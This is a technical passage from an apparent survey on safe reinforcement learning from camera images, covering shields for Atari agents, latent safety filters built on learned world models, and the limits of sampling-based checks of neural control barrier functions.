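The other three tasks, in which the Point robot reaches goals, pushes a block or drives in circles, are more informative. Every algorithm earned less reward with the robot's own camera than with the usual measurements, and even less with the outside view. None learned to push the block from the outside view. The results also varied more between runs, and the safe algorithms had more trouble staying within the limit, so their lower reward did not reliably come with more safety.

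Tomilin and colleagues conclude that learning safe policies from pixels remains largely unsolved. Their experiments support this for the algorithms they tested, which used a fairly small image network and learned directly from experience. They did not test methods such as SafeDreamer, which plan with a learned model of the world.

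## Can shields protect agents that see only pixels?

A shield checks actions from outside the policy, so in principle it could protect an agent that learns from images. Researchers have tested this mainly on games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. The complete state of such a game fits into 128 bytes of memory and a few registers and timers. The game uses that state to compute the image the agent sees, which has 210 by 160 colour pixels, or 100,800 numbers.

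A designer could let a shield read the game's memory instead of the image, as Alshiekh and colleagues did in their Atari test. But the algorithm that builds an exact shield also needs to know which states exist and where each action can lead. The 128 bytes of memory alone can take about $10^{308}$ different values. Jansen and colleagues reduced Pac-Man to $10^{12}$ states by leaving out everything irrelevant to safety, which they could do because they knew the rules. The rules of an Atari game are hidden inside its emulator, the program that imitates the console, and nobody has a compact model of what matters for safety. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, found it difficult to tell from the memory whether even a simple rule had been broken, so they checked their rules against the life counter, the score and the colours of particular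 pixels.

### Looking ahead in the emulator

Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games, ranging from demanding ones, such as never losing a life, to easy ones, such as not firing so often in *Assault* that the gun overheats. They tested seven agents trained with five well-known algorithms, running each agent 30 times per game, each time after a different period of inactivity. Nothing else in the test was random, so the 30 runs covered every possible outcome. An agent that passed all of them provably satisfied the property under these conditions.

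Only 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and property passed. All seven agents violated 24 of the properties, including the one about overheating, and only four properties held for all seven. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, but no algorithm satisfied even half of the properties.

The researchers then added a bounded prescience shield, which tries actions in the emulator before the agent plays them. It first simulates what the agent would do over the next $H$ steps. If this leads to a violation, the shield tries other sequences of actions. It then picks the agent's highest-ranked action that begins a safe sequence. If there is no safe sequence, the agent takes its original action.

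Unlike an exact shield, this method does not guarantee safety for all future time, because a sequence that is safe for five steps may end in a state where every possible sixth step breaks the rule.

With $H = 5$, the shield repaired all the "shallow" properties for the two agents tested, DQN and IQN. A property is shallow if the agent could always have avoided violating it by acting differently within the previous ten frames, as with overheating. However, DQN violated 26 properties and IQN violated 21 in every run, with or without the shield. In *Bowling*, for example, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after a bad throw. The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With 18 actions, there are about 1.9 million sequences of five steps and $10^{125}$ of 100 steps. The shield usually finds a safe sequence without trying them all, but long horizons are still infeasible.

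It also needs the emulator while the agent is acting, and a robot in a warehouse has no emulator of the warehouse.

### Replacing the emulator with a learned model

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) uses a latent world model, a neural network that compresses observations into an internal state and predicts how that state changes. The method extends Dreamer, an agent that learns its policy inside such a model, with an output that classifies each latent state as safe or unsafe. The latent shield simulates 10 or 20 possible futures after the agent's proposed action. If too many contain a predicted violation, the shield looks for another action that seems safe, and if it finds none, the agent acts at random.

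This second step gives up both the true dynamics and the exhaustive search. He et al. state that their method lacks the formal guarantee of earlier shields, because its safety depends on how accurately the model captures the environment. The agent also has to violate the rules during training, since the classifier needs examples of violations. The shield stays off at first, because an untrained classifier might label every state unsafe and stop the agent from exploring.

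The researchers' image-based task for this method was a small grid with forbidden squares, shown to the agent as a 64-by-64-pixel picture. They didn't test the method on Atari. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Grid | Measure | No shield | Latent shield | Bounded prescience shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Violations per test episode | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Fixed | Violations in training | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
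| Newly generated | Violations per test episode | 33.7 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Newly generated | Violations in training | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |

The latent shield prevented most violations after training but hardly any during training on new grids. The shield with access to the simulator prevented all violations, although its agent earned less reward.

The simulator was less of an advantage in a task where a car had to stop near a cliff and its controls stuck half the time. The car fell 0.22 times per episode with the bounded prescience shield, 0.18 times with the latent shield and 0.54 times without a shield. The bounded prescience shield looks for a sequence of actions that stays safe, but a stuck control can prevent the car from following it.

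### Approximate shielding, step by step

The third step tries to extend how far the shield can see. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, added a backup policy that learns only to avoid predicted costs. They also added two safety critics, networks that estimate the future cost of following the agent's ordinary policy. Later that year, they developed the method further in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), or AMBS, which uses a newer version of Dreamer. It makes each decision as follows:

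1. The world model combines the new image with its record of earlier ones into a latent state.
2. The task policy, which learns only from reward, proposes an action.
3. The world model simulates 512 futures of 15 steps each. Every future starts with the proposed action and continues with the task policy.
4. For each future, the program adds up the predicted costs, multiplying by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each further step. It then adds the lower of the two critics' estimates of what comes afterwards.
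5. A future counts as safe if the total is below $\gamma^{T-1}C$, where $C$ is the cost of a violation and $T = 30$ is the number of steps the shield should cover.
6. If the share of safe futures is at least $1-\Delta+\epsilon$, the agent executes the proposed action. Otherwise, it executes an action from the backup policy.

The tolerated risk $\Delta$ was 0.1 and the margin for estimation error $\epsilon$ was 0.09. The shield therefore required at least 99% of futures to be safe, so at most 5 of the 512 could be unsafe.

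The threshold in the fifth step works because a violation at step $t$ has a discounted cost of $\gamma^{t-1}C$, which is at least $\gamma^{T-1}C$ for any violation within 30 steps. But a critic estimates the average cost over many possible continuations. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the value in the first paper, the threshold is about $0.97C$. If the task policy has a 90% chance of violating the rule soon after a simulated future ends, an accurate critic would estimate a cost of about $0.9C$, so the shield would still count that future as safe. The critics therefore help the shield detect violations beyond the end of the simulation mainly when those violations are almost certain.

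The fallback is also weaker than that of an exact shield, which substitutes an action it has already verified. The backup policy here is another neural network, and at the start of training it has not yet learned how to stay safe.

### What the sampling bound covers

Let $\mu$ be the true probability that the agent stays safe over the horizon, and $\tilde\mu$ the share of safe futures among $m$ samples. If the samples come from the true dynamics, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives

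$$\Pr\big[\,|\tilde\mu-\mu|\ge\epsilon\,\big] \le 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$$

Keeping the right-hand side at or below $\delta$ requires

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

About $\ln(200)/0.005 \approx 1{,}060$ simulated traces per decision are enough for an error of at most $\epsilon = 0.05$ with 99% confidence ($\delta = 0.01$). The formula does not depend on the number of states or pixels, so the same number of traces is enough for a pendulum and for an Atari game. This makes sampling attractive for systems too large for exact model checking.

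However, the proposition assumes that the samples come from the true dynamics, while the program samples from a learned model, so the inequality shows only that $\tilde\mu$ is close to the probability of safety within the model. The experiments easily met this weaker condition. If the risk under the model were 10%, the chance of at most 5 of 512 sampled futures failing would be less than one in a trillion. But drawing more samples from the model would not show whether it matches the true dynamics.

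The first paper does not prove a bound for learned models and leaves that to future work. The second proves one, but it requires four times as many traces (about 4,240 in the example) and a limit on the model's one-step error in every state. The Atari experiments did not establish such a limit.

Even a valid guarantee at these settings would be modest, because it would allow a 10% risk of a violation in the next 30 steps, about two seconds of play. If every two-second period carried that risk independently, the agent would have only a 35% chance of playing for 20 seconds without a violation.

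### The Atari scores

Goodall and Belardinelli first tested approximate shielding on two games, with one training run of 40 million frames per setting. In *Assault*, the shield reduced violations from 11,726 to 8,579 and raised the best score from 34,753 to 57,504. In *Seaquest*, where a submarine rescues divers and must surface for oxygen, violations fell from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score also fell, from 11,400 to 7,040.

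AMBS covered five games, again with one run each. Each agent made 10 million decisions during training, so 100,000 violations are 1% of decisions if each violation counts once.

| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, AMBS | Violations, Lagrangian | Best score, no shield | Best score, AMBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| *DoubleDunk* | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 | 24 | 24 |
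| *Enduro* | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| *KungFuMaster* | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| *Seaquest* | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The reductions range from 21% in *Enduro* to 97% in *KungFuMaster*. The large ones are unlikely to be due to chance, but a single run can't show how much the smaller ones would vary. Rainbow, which has no safety mechanism, committed 108,000 violations in *Enduro*, fewer than the shielded agent. The scores are even less certain, because each is from the best episode of one run. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that AMBS scored well because safe play and high scores go together in these games.

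### Robots with a camera

That explanation does not apply to Safety Gym, where the shortest route to the goal often leads through a hazard. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) trained agents there on 64-by-64-pixel images. Plain AMBS produced highly variable returns. They suspect that the two policies worked against each other, with the task policy repeatedly steering into the hazard because its reward did not reflect the danger, and the backup policy repeatedly braking.

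They therefore trained the task policy on predicted costs as well as reward. With the simplest penalty for those costs, AMBS had 43% to 63% fewer violations than a Lagrangian version of Dreamer, averaged over five runs on each of three tasks. On the easiest task, it had 9,354 violations in a million frames, compared with 24,996 for the Lagrangian version. Its average return was lower on all three tasks, for example 10.6 instead of 15.8 on the hardest. Training with this penalty also became unstable when extended to 10 million frames, but two more complex penalties avoided the problem.

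The accompanying theorem extends the learned-model bound to continuous states and actions, but it still requires the model's predictions to be close to the true dynamics in every state. For some simple families of systems, existing theory gives how much data this requires. For camera images, the argument also assumes that the latent state keeps all the information in past observations that matters for predicting the true state.

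### A budget for risk

The shield in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and then switching to the backup policy, which learns to maximise the probability of never breaking the rule. AMBS instead estimates the risk if the agent continues with the task policy. RECREG's approach is closer to an exact shield, which checks whether a safe way to continue exists.

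RECREG also limits risk over the whole run. Each step $t$ has a threshold $\epsilon_t$, and the thresholds sum to at most $\epsilon$, the total risk allowed. A theorem shows that the probability of ever breaking the rule is at most $\epsilon$ if the backup policy is safe enough from every starting state and the shield checks each threshold correctly. The theorem applies to any task policy, including a neural network.

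How the shield can check the thresholds depends on what the designer knows:

- **Exact mode:** the designer supplies the true transition probabilities, and the guarantee holds from the first step of training.
- **Model-based mode:** the program estimates the probabilities by counting transitions. The guarantee holds with high probability once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough.
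- **Model-free mode:** the program learns the risk directly, and the guarantee applies only once learning has converged.

All three modes also assume that the risk of any dangerous action becomes apparent within a known number of steps. With a horizon of 10, a permitted error of 0.01 and 100 states, the model-based theorem requires around 100 million visits to each state-action pair, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The visits required for a single pair are ten times the number of decisions an AMBS agent made in an entire Atari training run.

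In small environments, the exact mode performed about as the theory predicts. Agents in a miniature Pac-Man game stayed safe in 99.7% of episodes, above the required 99%. In a media-streaming problem, the measured rate was 95.1%, below the required 96% but within statistical error.

For images, RECREG again uses Dreamer's world model and simulated futures. Goodall and Belardinelli tested it on *Seaquest* with two rules, using five runs each. One rule combined requirements on surfacing, oxygen and enemies, and the other required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Under both rules, RECREG earned higher returns than AMBS and the Lagrangian method, with a low violation rate. The first rule is so close to good play that an unconstrained agent also rarely broke it.

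Goodall and Belardinelli claim safety for this version only if the model is correctly calibrated, that is, if its predicted risks match the true ones. Checking small risks by sampling also takes many simulated futures. Spreading a total risk of 5% evenly over 1,000 steps leaves 0.005% per step. Even if no simulated future fails, establishing such a low risk with 99% confidence takes about 92,000 futures per decision. A designer can choose larger thresholds, but Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the theorem's guarantee no longer applies when thresholds are treated as free settings.

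### Which parts of the shield survive

In all of these methods, a separate component still checks each proposed action and can replace it. This clearly reduces violations in many image-based tasks.

The specification still provides training labels, but the shield no longer applies it directly to future states. An exact shield for the second *Seaquest* rule would count the 30 steps after each rescue with an automaton. In the image-based version of RECREG, the neural network must learn to keep this count and to predict when the submarine will be late.

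The proof carries over only partly to agents that see only pixels. With the emulator and no randomness, a bounded prescience shield provably finds a safe sequence of five steps whenever one exists. With a learned model, the theorems assume that the model is accurate enough, and none of the image experiments proves that it is.

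## What does a guarantee mean when the model of the world is learned?

A proof about a learned model applies to the real system only if someone can bound the difference between the model and the system. The guarantees for the image-based shields simply assume that the learned models are accurate enough. A short calculation shows how accurate a model would have to be.

### How small errors add up

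In each state, the real system and the model both assign probabilities to what happens next. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Suppose this distance is at most $\alpha$ in every state. One can then run the system and the model side by side with linked random draws, so that from the same state they move to the same next state with probability at least $1-\alpha$. After $H$ steps, they are still together with probability at least $(1-\alpha)^H$. In that case, either both have broken the constraint or neither has. The predicted probability $\hat p$ of a violation within $H$ steps and the true probability $p$ therefore satisfy

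$$|\hat p - p| \le 1-(1-\alpha)^H \le H\alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the simple bound $H\alpha$ allows an error of 15 percentage points over 15 steps. Over 100 steps it allows 100 points, so it rules nothing out. The sharper expression gives 14 and 63 points, and a system can reach both values. If a robot has a 1% chance of slipping off a ledge at each step and the model leaves out slipping, the predicted risk is always zero, but the true risk is 14% after 15 steps and 63% after 100.

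Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem for learned models limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. For a 30-step horizon and the error margin of 0.09 used in their experiments, it requires a total variation distance of at most 0.0015 in every state. They call this assumption quite strong and suggest it may only need to hold in the states that matter for safety. Their proof compares the average distributions of visited states. This is not enough in general, because a system that fails briefly in many runs can have the same average distribution as one that fails for a long time in a few. The side-by-side argument avoids this problem and gives the same bound.

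Total variation can also make small errors look as bad as large ones when a system has no randomness. If the model places a robot arm one millimetre from its true position, the predicted and true outcomes don't overlap, so $\alpha$ is 1, its maximum. Measuring the error as a distance reflects its size, but that distance can grow with each step. If each step adds an error of 1 millimetre and increases existing errors by 10%, the total reaches about 3 centimetres after 15 steps and 138 metres after 100.

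### Why $\alpha$ is so hard to bound

Testing a model on recorded data measures its average error, but $\alpha$ is its largest error in any state. A model that is perfect in 999 out of 1,000 equally common states and completely wrong in the last has an average error of 0.001 and an $\alpha$ of 1. The largest errors are also likely to be in dangerous states, where data is scarce because collecting it means letting the robot fail.

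*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that must avoid two obstacles. The model's training images never showed the car entering one of them. When the model had to predict what would happen if the car drove into that obstacle, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere. A safety check based on this prediction would approve the collision.

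A bound for unvisited states needs an assumption that connects them to visited ones. In their pendulum experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues assumed a limit on how sharply the dynamics can vary. Such a limit is plausible when the state is an angle and a speed, but much harder to justify when it is hundreds of numbers that a neural network has computed from an image.

### Safe policies trained inside a world model

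The best-known vision-based methods use a learned model to train or plan a policy with low cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAMBDA, which draws several plausible models from the same data and uses the highest reward estimate and the highest cost estimate among them. This makes it optimistic about the task and pessimistic about safety. The paper tests LAMBDA on Safety Gym tasks with camera images. According to Goodall and Belardinelli, this work showed that model-based agents can learn most such tasks in 1 to 2 million frames, compared with about 10 million for agents without a model. The pessimism protects the agent only where the sampled models disagree, because a hazard that all of them omit is also missing from the highest cost estimate.

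SafeDreamer (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) adds cost predictions and a Lagrange multiplier to the Dreamer agent, and can also search for low-cost action sequences inside the world model. The paper reports nearly zero cost on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including some with only camera input. This result is empirical, and no theorem bounds the cost in the real environment. Low final costs also don't imply safe training. In Goodall and Belardinelli's tests, a similar Lagrangian agent committed thousands of violations during training.

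*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) includes a theorem about safety during learning. The agent explores where its model is uncertain, but only with policies that meet the cost limit under every model that remains plausible. The proof requires regular dynamics, a safe starting point and error margins that contain the true dynamics everywhere with high probability. The guarantee limits only the expected cost. For camera images, the paper uses a practical variant with neural networks, and nobody has shown that this variant's error margins contain the true dynamics as the theorem requires.

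### Reachability inside a world model

A latent safety filter applies the Hamilton–Jacobi method from the first section to the internal state of a world model. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) developed it in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* for failures that are easy to see but hard to write as equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

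They first train a world model on recorded images and actions. People or a simulator label the images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns a margin $\ell(z)$ that is negative for latent states $z$ that look like failures. The value function then satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z'_a)\Big\}$$

where $z'_a$ is the model's prediction after action $a$. A negative value means that, according to the model, the robot will fail whatever it does. Since the latent state can have hundreds of dimensions, a grid is out of the question, and the researchers approximate $V$ with reinforcement learning. During operation, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action. If the predicted value is too low, a learned safety policy takes over.

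Nakamura and colleagues first used a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid method could compute the correct answer. The filter received 128-by-128-pixel images and the car's heading. It wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. The image-based safety policy succeeded from 240 of 250 starting states where the exact controller can always avoid the obstacle, and a policy trained by the same method on the true state succeeded from 246. Using images lowered the success rate only slightly, but neither learned policy matched the exact controller's hard guarantee.

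In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. Without a filter, the arm toppled a block in 36% of 50 trials. The latent filter reduced this to 20% and raised the rate of safe success from 64% to 80%. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and they fell over at step 28.

The researchers then tested a real Franka arm that picked up an open bag of Skittles. They had trained its world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations in which sweets spilled. A deliberately poor policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one sweet spilled. The improvement is large, but with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate with the filter is about 8% to 55%.

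The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black tablecloth. With stiffer M&M's bags, it failed to prevent spills from two of the three varieties. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder encoded the bags as similar, but that the dynamics model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. They state that their implementation lacks formal assurances because the world model, the classifier and the value function may all contain errors. *AnySafe* (2025) extends the method by letting the user provide an image at run time to specify what to avoid, but it relies on the same learned components.

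### When the model is confidently wrong

UNISafe, a method by Seo and colleagues, trains several networks to predict the next latent state. It treats large differences between their predictions as a failure, so that the filter avoids unfamiliar states as well as known hazards.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to bound an error rate, sets the threshold. This guarantees that the filter will recognise familiar transitions as familiar with at least a chosen probability. The guarantee limits false alarms, but not how often the filter mistakes an unfamiliar transition for a familiar one, which is the error that causes accidents.

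Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, demonstrated this second error with a simulated car. They added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks' predictions still agreed inside the zone, and the car crashed despite UNISafe. A competing method that checks the value function for self-consistency also failed, because the function was consistent with the wrong model.

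The paper's own filter compares each prediction with what the camera shows one step later. It uses recent errors to choose a radius around the next predicted latent state, then searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value. When predictions become less accurate, the radius grows and the filter intervenes sooner. In the slippery zone, it intervened early enough to avoid the obstacle.

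Their theorem concerns the radius. With probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of steps in which the prediction error exceeds it is at most

$$\alpha_{\text{miss}} + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + r_T$$

The first two terms are error rates that the designer chooses, and $r_T$ shrinks as the number of steps $T$ grows. In the robot experiments, $\alpha_{\text{miss}}$ was 0.2 and the other two rates were 0.25, so $r_T$ was $17/T$. For a ten-second run at 15 steps per second, the theorem guarantees with 75% probability that the error stays inside the radius in at least 44% of steps. It guarantees nothing for runs of two seconds or less. The steps in which the error falls outside the radius may be the ones just before an accident. Even when the error stays inside the radius, safety depends on a learned value function and on a search that may miss the worst state.

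The experimental results are more encouraging than the theorem. Cao and Bansal compared their filter, UNISafe, with others in 480 runs on a real Franka arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed recorded successes and failures and counted how many failures each filter prevented. All the filters prevented a significant number under familiar conditions. When the world model received delayed images, UNISafe prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. It also did well when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, because it flagged the movement as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal state that UNISafe only reacts to errors it has observed and provides no formal safety guarantee.

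### What the encoder leaves out

A filter can also fail because the latent state lacks the relevant information. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studied a ball in a small maze with a randomly placed block, which was visible in the 64-by-64-pixel images. It counted an action as a hazard if the ball hit something during the action or while braking afterwards.

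Their filter has a conformal guarantee that does concern dangerous actions. It accepts a new hazard with probability at most 2% if the hazard comes from the same distribution as those used for calibration. If braking always works from a recoverable state, the chance of leaving the recoverable states in any one step is also at most 2%. The researchers compared three sources for the filter's latent state: the planner's own world model, a world model trained with safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

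| Latent state | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Episodes ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% | 4% |
| World model with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% | 7% |

The first three columns use recorded random actions, and the last two come from 150 episodes with a planner. Goals are counted only where the block did not cut off the route. All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as the theorem predicts, but the first accepted 15.3% of those caused by the block. The first filter could not detect the block. Its overall rate was still low because most hazards involved walls, which it could infer from the ball's position.

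Mootz and colleagues confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, and in 116 pairs it accepted the action in both. Goodall and Belardinelli's argument for extending their theorem to images assumes that the latent state keeps all the relevant information from past observations, but here the encoder discarded the block's position even though the block was clearly visible.

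A better classifier cannot recover information that the encoder has discarded. According to Mootz and colleagues, Lutkus and colleagues (2025) show that a barrier function on the latent state protects the true system, provided it keeps a margin proportional to the largest error of the latent dynamics over a region of states. Unlike $H\alpha$, this margin need not grow with the horizon, because a barrier function defines an invariant set. An earlier study by Mootz's group adds a second margin for how much safety can differ between states that the encoder merges. Computing either margin requires the true state, which a robot with only a camera does not have.

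### Proofs about an abstraction and about a camera

Two other approaches restore a formal statement by narrowing what it covers. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2022), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction of Markov Decision Processes*, compress an environment into a discrete latent model that a model checker can analyse. They then measure how far the model's transitions differ from the real ones while a particular policy is running. If this average difference is $\alpha$ and later violations count less by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, the discounted probability of a violation differs between model and environment by at most

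$$\frac{\gamma\alpha}{1-\gamma}$$

on average over the states that the policy visits. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, this is about 10 percentage points.

Because $\alpha$ is now an average, researchers can estimate it from samples with a known confidence. The proof covers one fixed policy and the states that policy normally visits. It does not bound the error in rare states, and a different policy needs new measurements. The experiments used small control problems, such as balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft with eight observed variables.

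In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) modelled the camera instead. They tested this on TaxiNet, a neural network that uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft near the centre of a runway. They trained a second network to generate runway images from the aircraft's position, its heading and a few numbers representing other variation in the images. Joining the two networks produced a single network with few enough inputs for existing verification tools to analyse. The researchers proved that the controller keeps the simulated aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

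This proof covers every image the generator can produce within the analysed range, but not a shadow, a patch of snow or a dirty lens that the generator cannot reproduce. Katz and colleagues therefore also measured how well the generator covers plausible images, but a measurement on samples cannot prove that it covers them all.

### Is a guarantee about the model still useful?

One argument for proving a policy safe in a learned model is that any remaining failure must then come from the model or the specification, so engineers know where to look. The model also doesn't have to be right about everything. A robot can avoid dropping a bag even if its model gets the colour of the sky wrong. Incomplete knowledge can also make a safety filter more cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model without any right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could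 prevent a collision.

The main objection is that a filter changes which states the robot visits and which actions it takes. As *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes, an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. A search for the safest-looking action tends to select these errors. Suppose a robot has 100 possible actions, all of which lead to a crash, and the model mistakes each for safe with an independent probability of 1%. There is a 63% chance that at least one looks safe, in which case the safety policy will choose an action that leads to a crash. The policy also takes over mainly near failures, where training data are scarce.

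Some experimental evidence supports this objection. In Cao and Bansal's simulated task with a robot arm, UNISafe often drove the arm into unfamiliar states and left it stuck there, even though the method penalises such states. Cao and Bansal also acknowledge that filtering can invalidate their theorem, because the calibration data may not contain the recovery movements that the filter causes. Mootz and colleagues likewise calibrated their filter on random actions and left an extension to a planner's actions for future work.

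The filters helped despite this shift. In the maze, the unfiltered planner collided in 48% of episodes, compared with 7% with the separate safety encoder, and both reached 72% of the reachable goals. The objection therefore refutes the claim that the original guarantee still holds once the filter is running, but it doesn't show that the filter fails to reduce accidents.

Developers can repair part of the statistical argument by keeping the filter fixed and collecting new data while it runs. If $n$ independent runs contain no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate under the same conditions is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Even with no spills, the 15 runs with the bag of Skittles would have shown only that the rate was below about 18%.

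## What is lost when neural safety certificates are checked by sampling instead of proof?

Counting runs without a failure, as with the bag of Skittles, is one way to judge a filter whose model of the world may be wrong. Researchers often rely on similar counts even when they know the system's equations exactly and only the certificate is learned, as a neural network trained to serve as a control barrier function (CBF) or a reachability value function. A proof is possible in principle, but it takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables, while sampling does not.

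### How a network learns a certificate

Older methods for finding a control barrier function (CBF) generally need polynomial equations (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*). A neural network $h_\theta$ can handle almost any equations, and a larger network can describe a more complicated safe region.

To train it, a programmer samples states and turns each condition for a CBF into a penalty. A simple version of the loss is

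$$\operatorname*{mean}_{s\ \text{unsafe}} \max\{0,\, h_\theta(s)\} \;+\; \operatorname*{mean}_{h_\theta(s)\ge 0} \max\big\{0,\; -\max_a \dot h_\theta(s,a) - \alpha(h_\theta(s))\big\}$$

The first term penalises unsafe states that the network classifies as safe. The second penalises states classified as safe where $h_\theta$ falls too fast even under the best action. Both terms are zero if $h_\theta$ is negative everywhere, so the loss also needs a term that encourages a large safe region.

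Many methods then alternate between training the network and searching for counterexamples, which are states where a condition fails, and add each counterexample to the training data. When the search finds no more counterexamples, the network is a certificate only if the search covered every state. If the search only sampled states, a condition could still fail at a state it didn't check.

The cart from the first section shows that a certificate can have a low loss and still be invalid. Its correct certificate is $h = 2x - v^2$. Suppose a network has learned $\tilde h = 2.02x - v^2$, a 1% error in one coefficient. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the average loss over states where the cart approaches the wall is about 0.0001. But under full braking $\tilde h$ changes at the rate $-2.02v + 2v = -0.02v$, so the condition fails at every point of the boundary where the cart is moving.

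About 0.5% of the approaching states that $\tilde h$ accepts are unsafe. A test that simulates full braking from 100 of these accepted states, chosen at random, would find no unsafe state 61% of the time.

### From samples to a bound

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the states in a claimed safe region lead to a failure. The chance that $N$ independent samples all pass is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. If all $N$ samples do pass, a tester can therefore state with confidence $1-\beta$ that

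$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{N}$$

A million samples without a failure bound the failure probability at about 7 in a million with 99.9% confidence. The $3/n$ rule from the previous section is the same formula with $\beta = 0.05$. The formula does not depend on the number of state variables, so a million samples without a failure give the same bound for a pendulum and a humanoid robot.

The bound also doesn't depend on how the network was trained. In a typical check, a program simulates the system under the learned safety policy from each sampled state. If the system avoids the unsafe region, that state is safe for the simulated period, whatever value the network assigned to it.

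The weakness is that $\varepsilon$ is a share of the sampled states. A safety filter with a reachability function typically lets the agent act freely until the system reaches the edge of the claimed region, and then takes over. A cart rewarded for covering ground quickly will keep accelerating until then. With $\tilde h$, the whole edge lies in the unsafe 0.5%. At eight metres from the wall, the filter starts braking at 4.02 metres per second, the cart needs 8.08 metres to stop, and it hits the wall at 0.4 metres per second. The filter takes over too late every time, even though it is true that at least 99% of the states in the region are safe.

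If the filter takes over in any set of states at most $M$ times as often as the sampler draws from it, the failure rate at takeover is at most $M\varepsilon$. With $M = 1{,}000$, a bound of 7 in a million becomes 0.7%. No finite $M$ exists for the cart, because the filter takes over at the edge of the region, which is a curve with zero area.

Uniform samples land near the edge of a region more often in higher-dimensional systems. Shrinking a region by 1% in every direction removes 2% of its area in two dimensions but 11% of its volume in twelve. However, an agent usually visits only a small part of the edge, and nothing ensures that the certificate is as accurate in that part as elsewhere.

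A proved control barrier function (CBF) keeps the system safe whatever the agent does, even if the agent tries to make it unsafe. Checking the CBF by sampling loses this guarantee, because the result depends on which states the agent visits.

### Covering the space with a grid

The grid check that Berkenkamp and colleagues used for the pendulum amounts to a proof because its margin covers the states between grid points. The margin is based on a limit on how sharply the condition can vary (a Lipschitz constant).

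With 20 points per axis, the number of checks is $20^n$ for $n$ state variables:

| State variables | Grid points | Time at a million checks per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | under a millisecond |
| 6 | 64 million | 64 seconds |
| 12 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 130 years |

The required margin also grows with the number of dimensions, because the corners of a cell lie farther from its centre. With twelve variables, keeping the same margin as the two-variable grid takes 49 points per axis instead of 20, which multiplies the number of checks by another 47,000.

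*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) describes this exponential growth as a common weakness of certificates learned from data, and avoids it for systems with a special ordering property. Vertovec and colleagues instead bound the network and its gradient over whole regions, which is also sound.

### DeepReach

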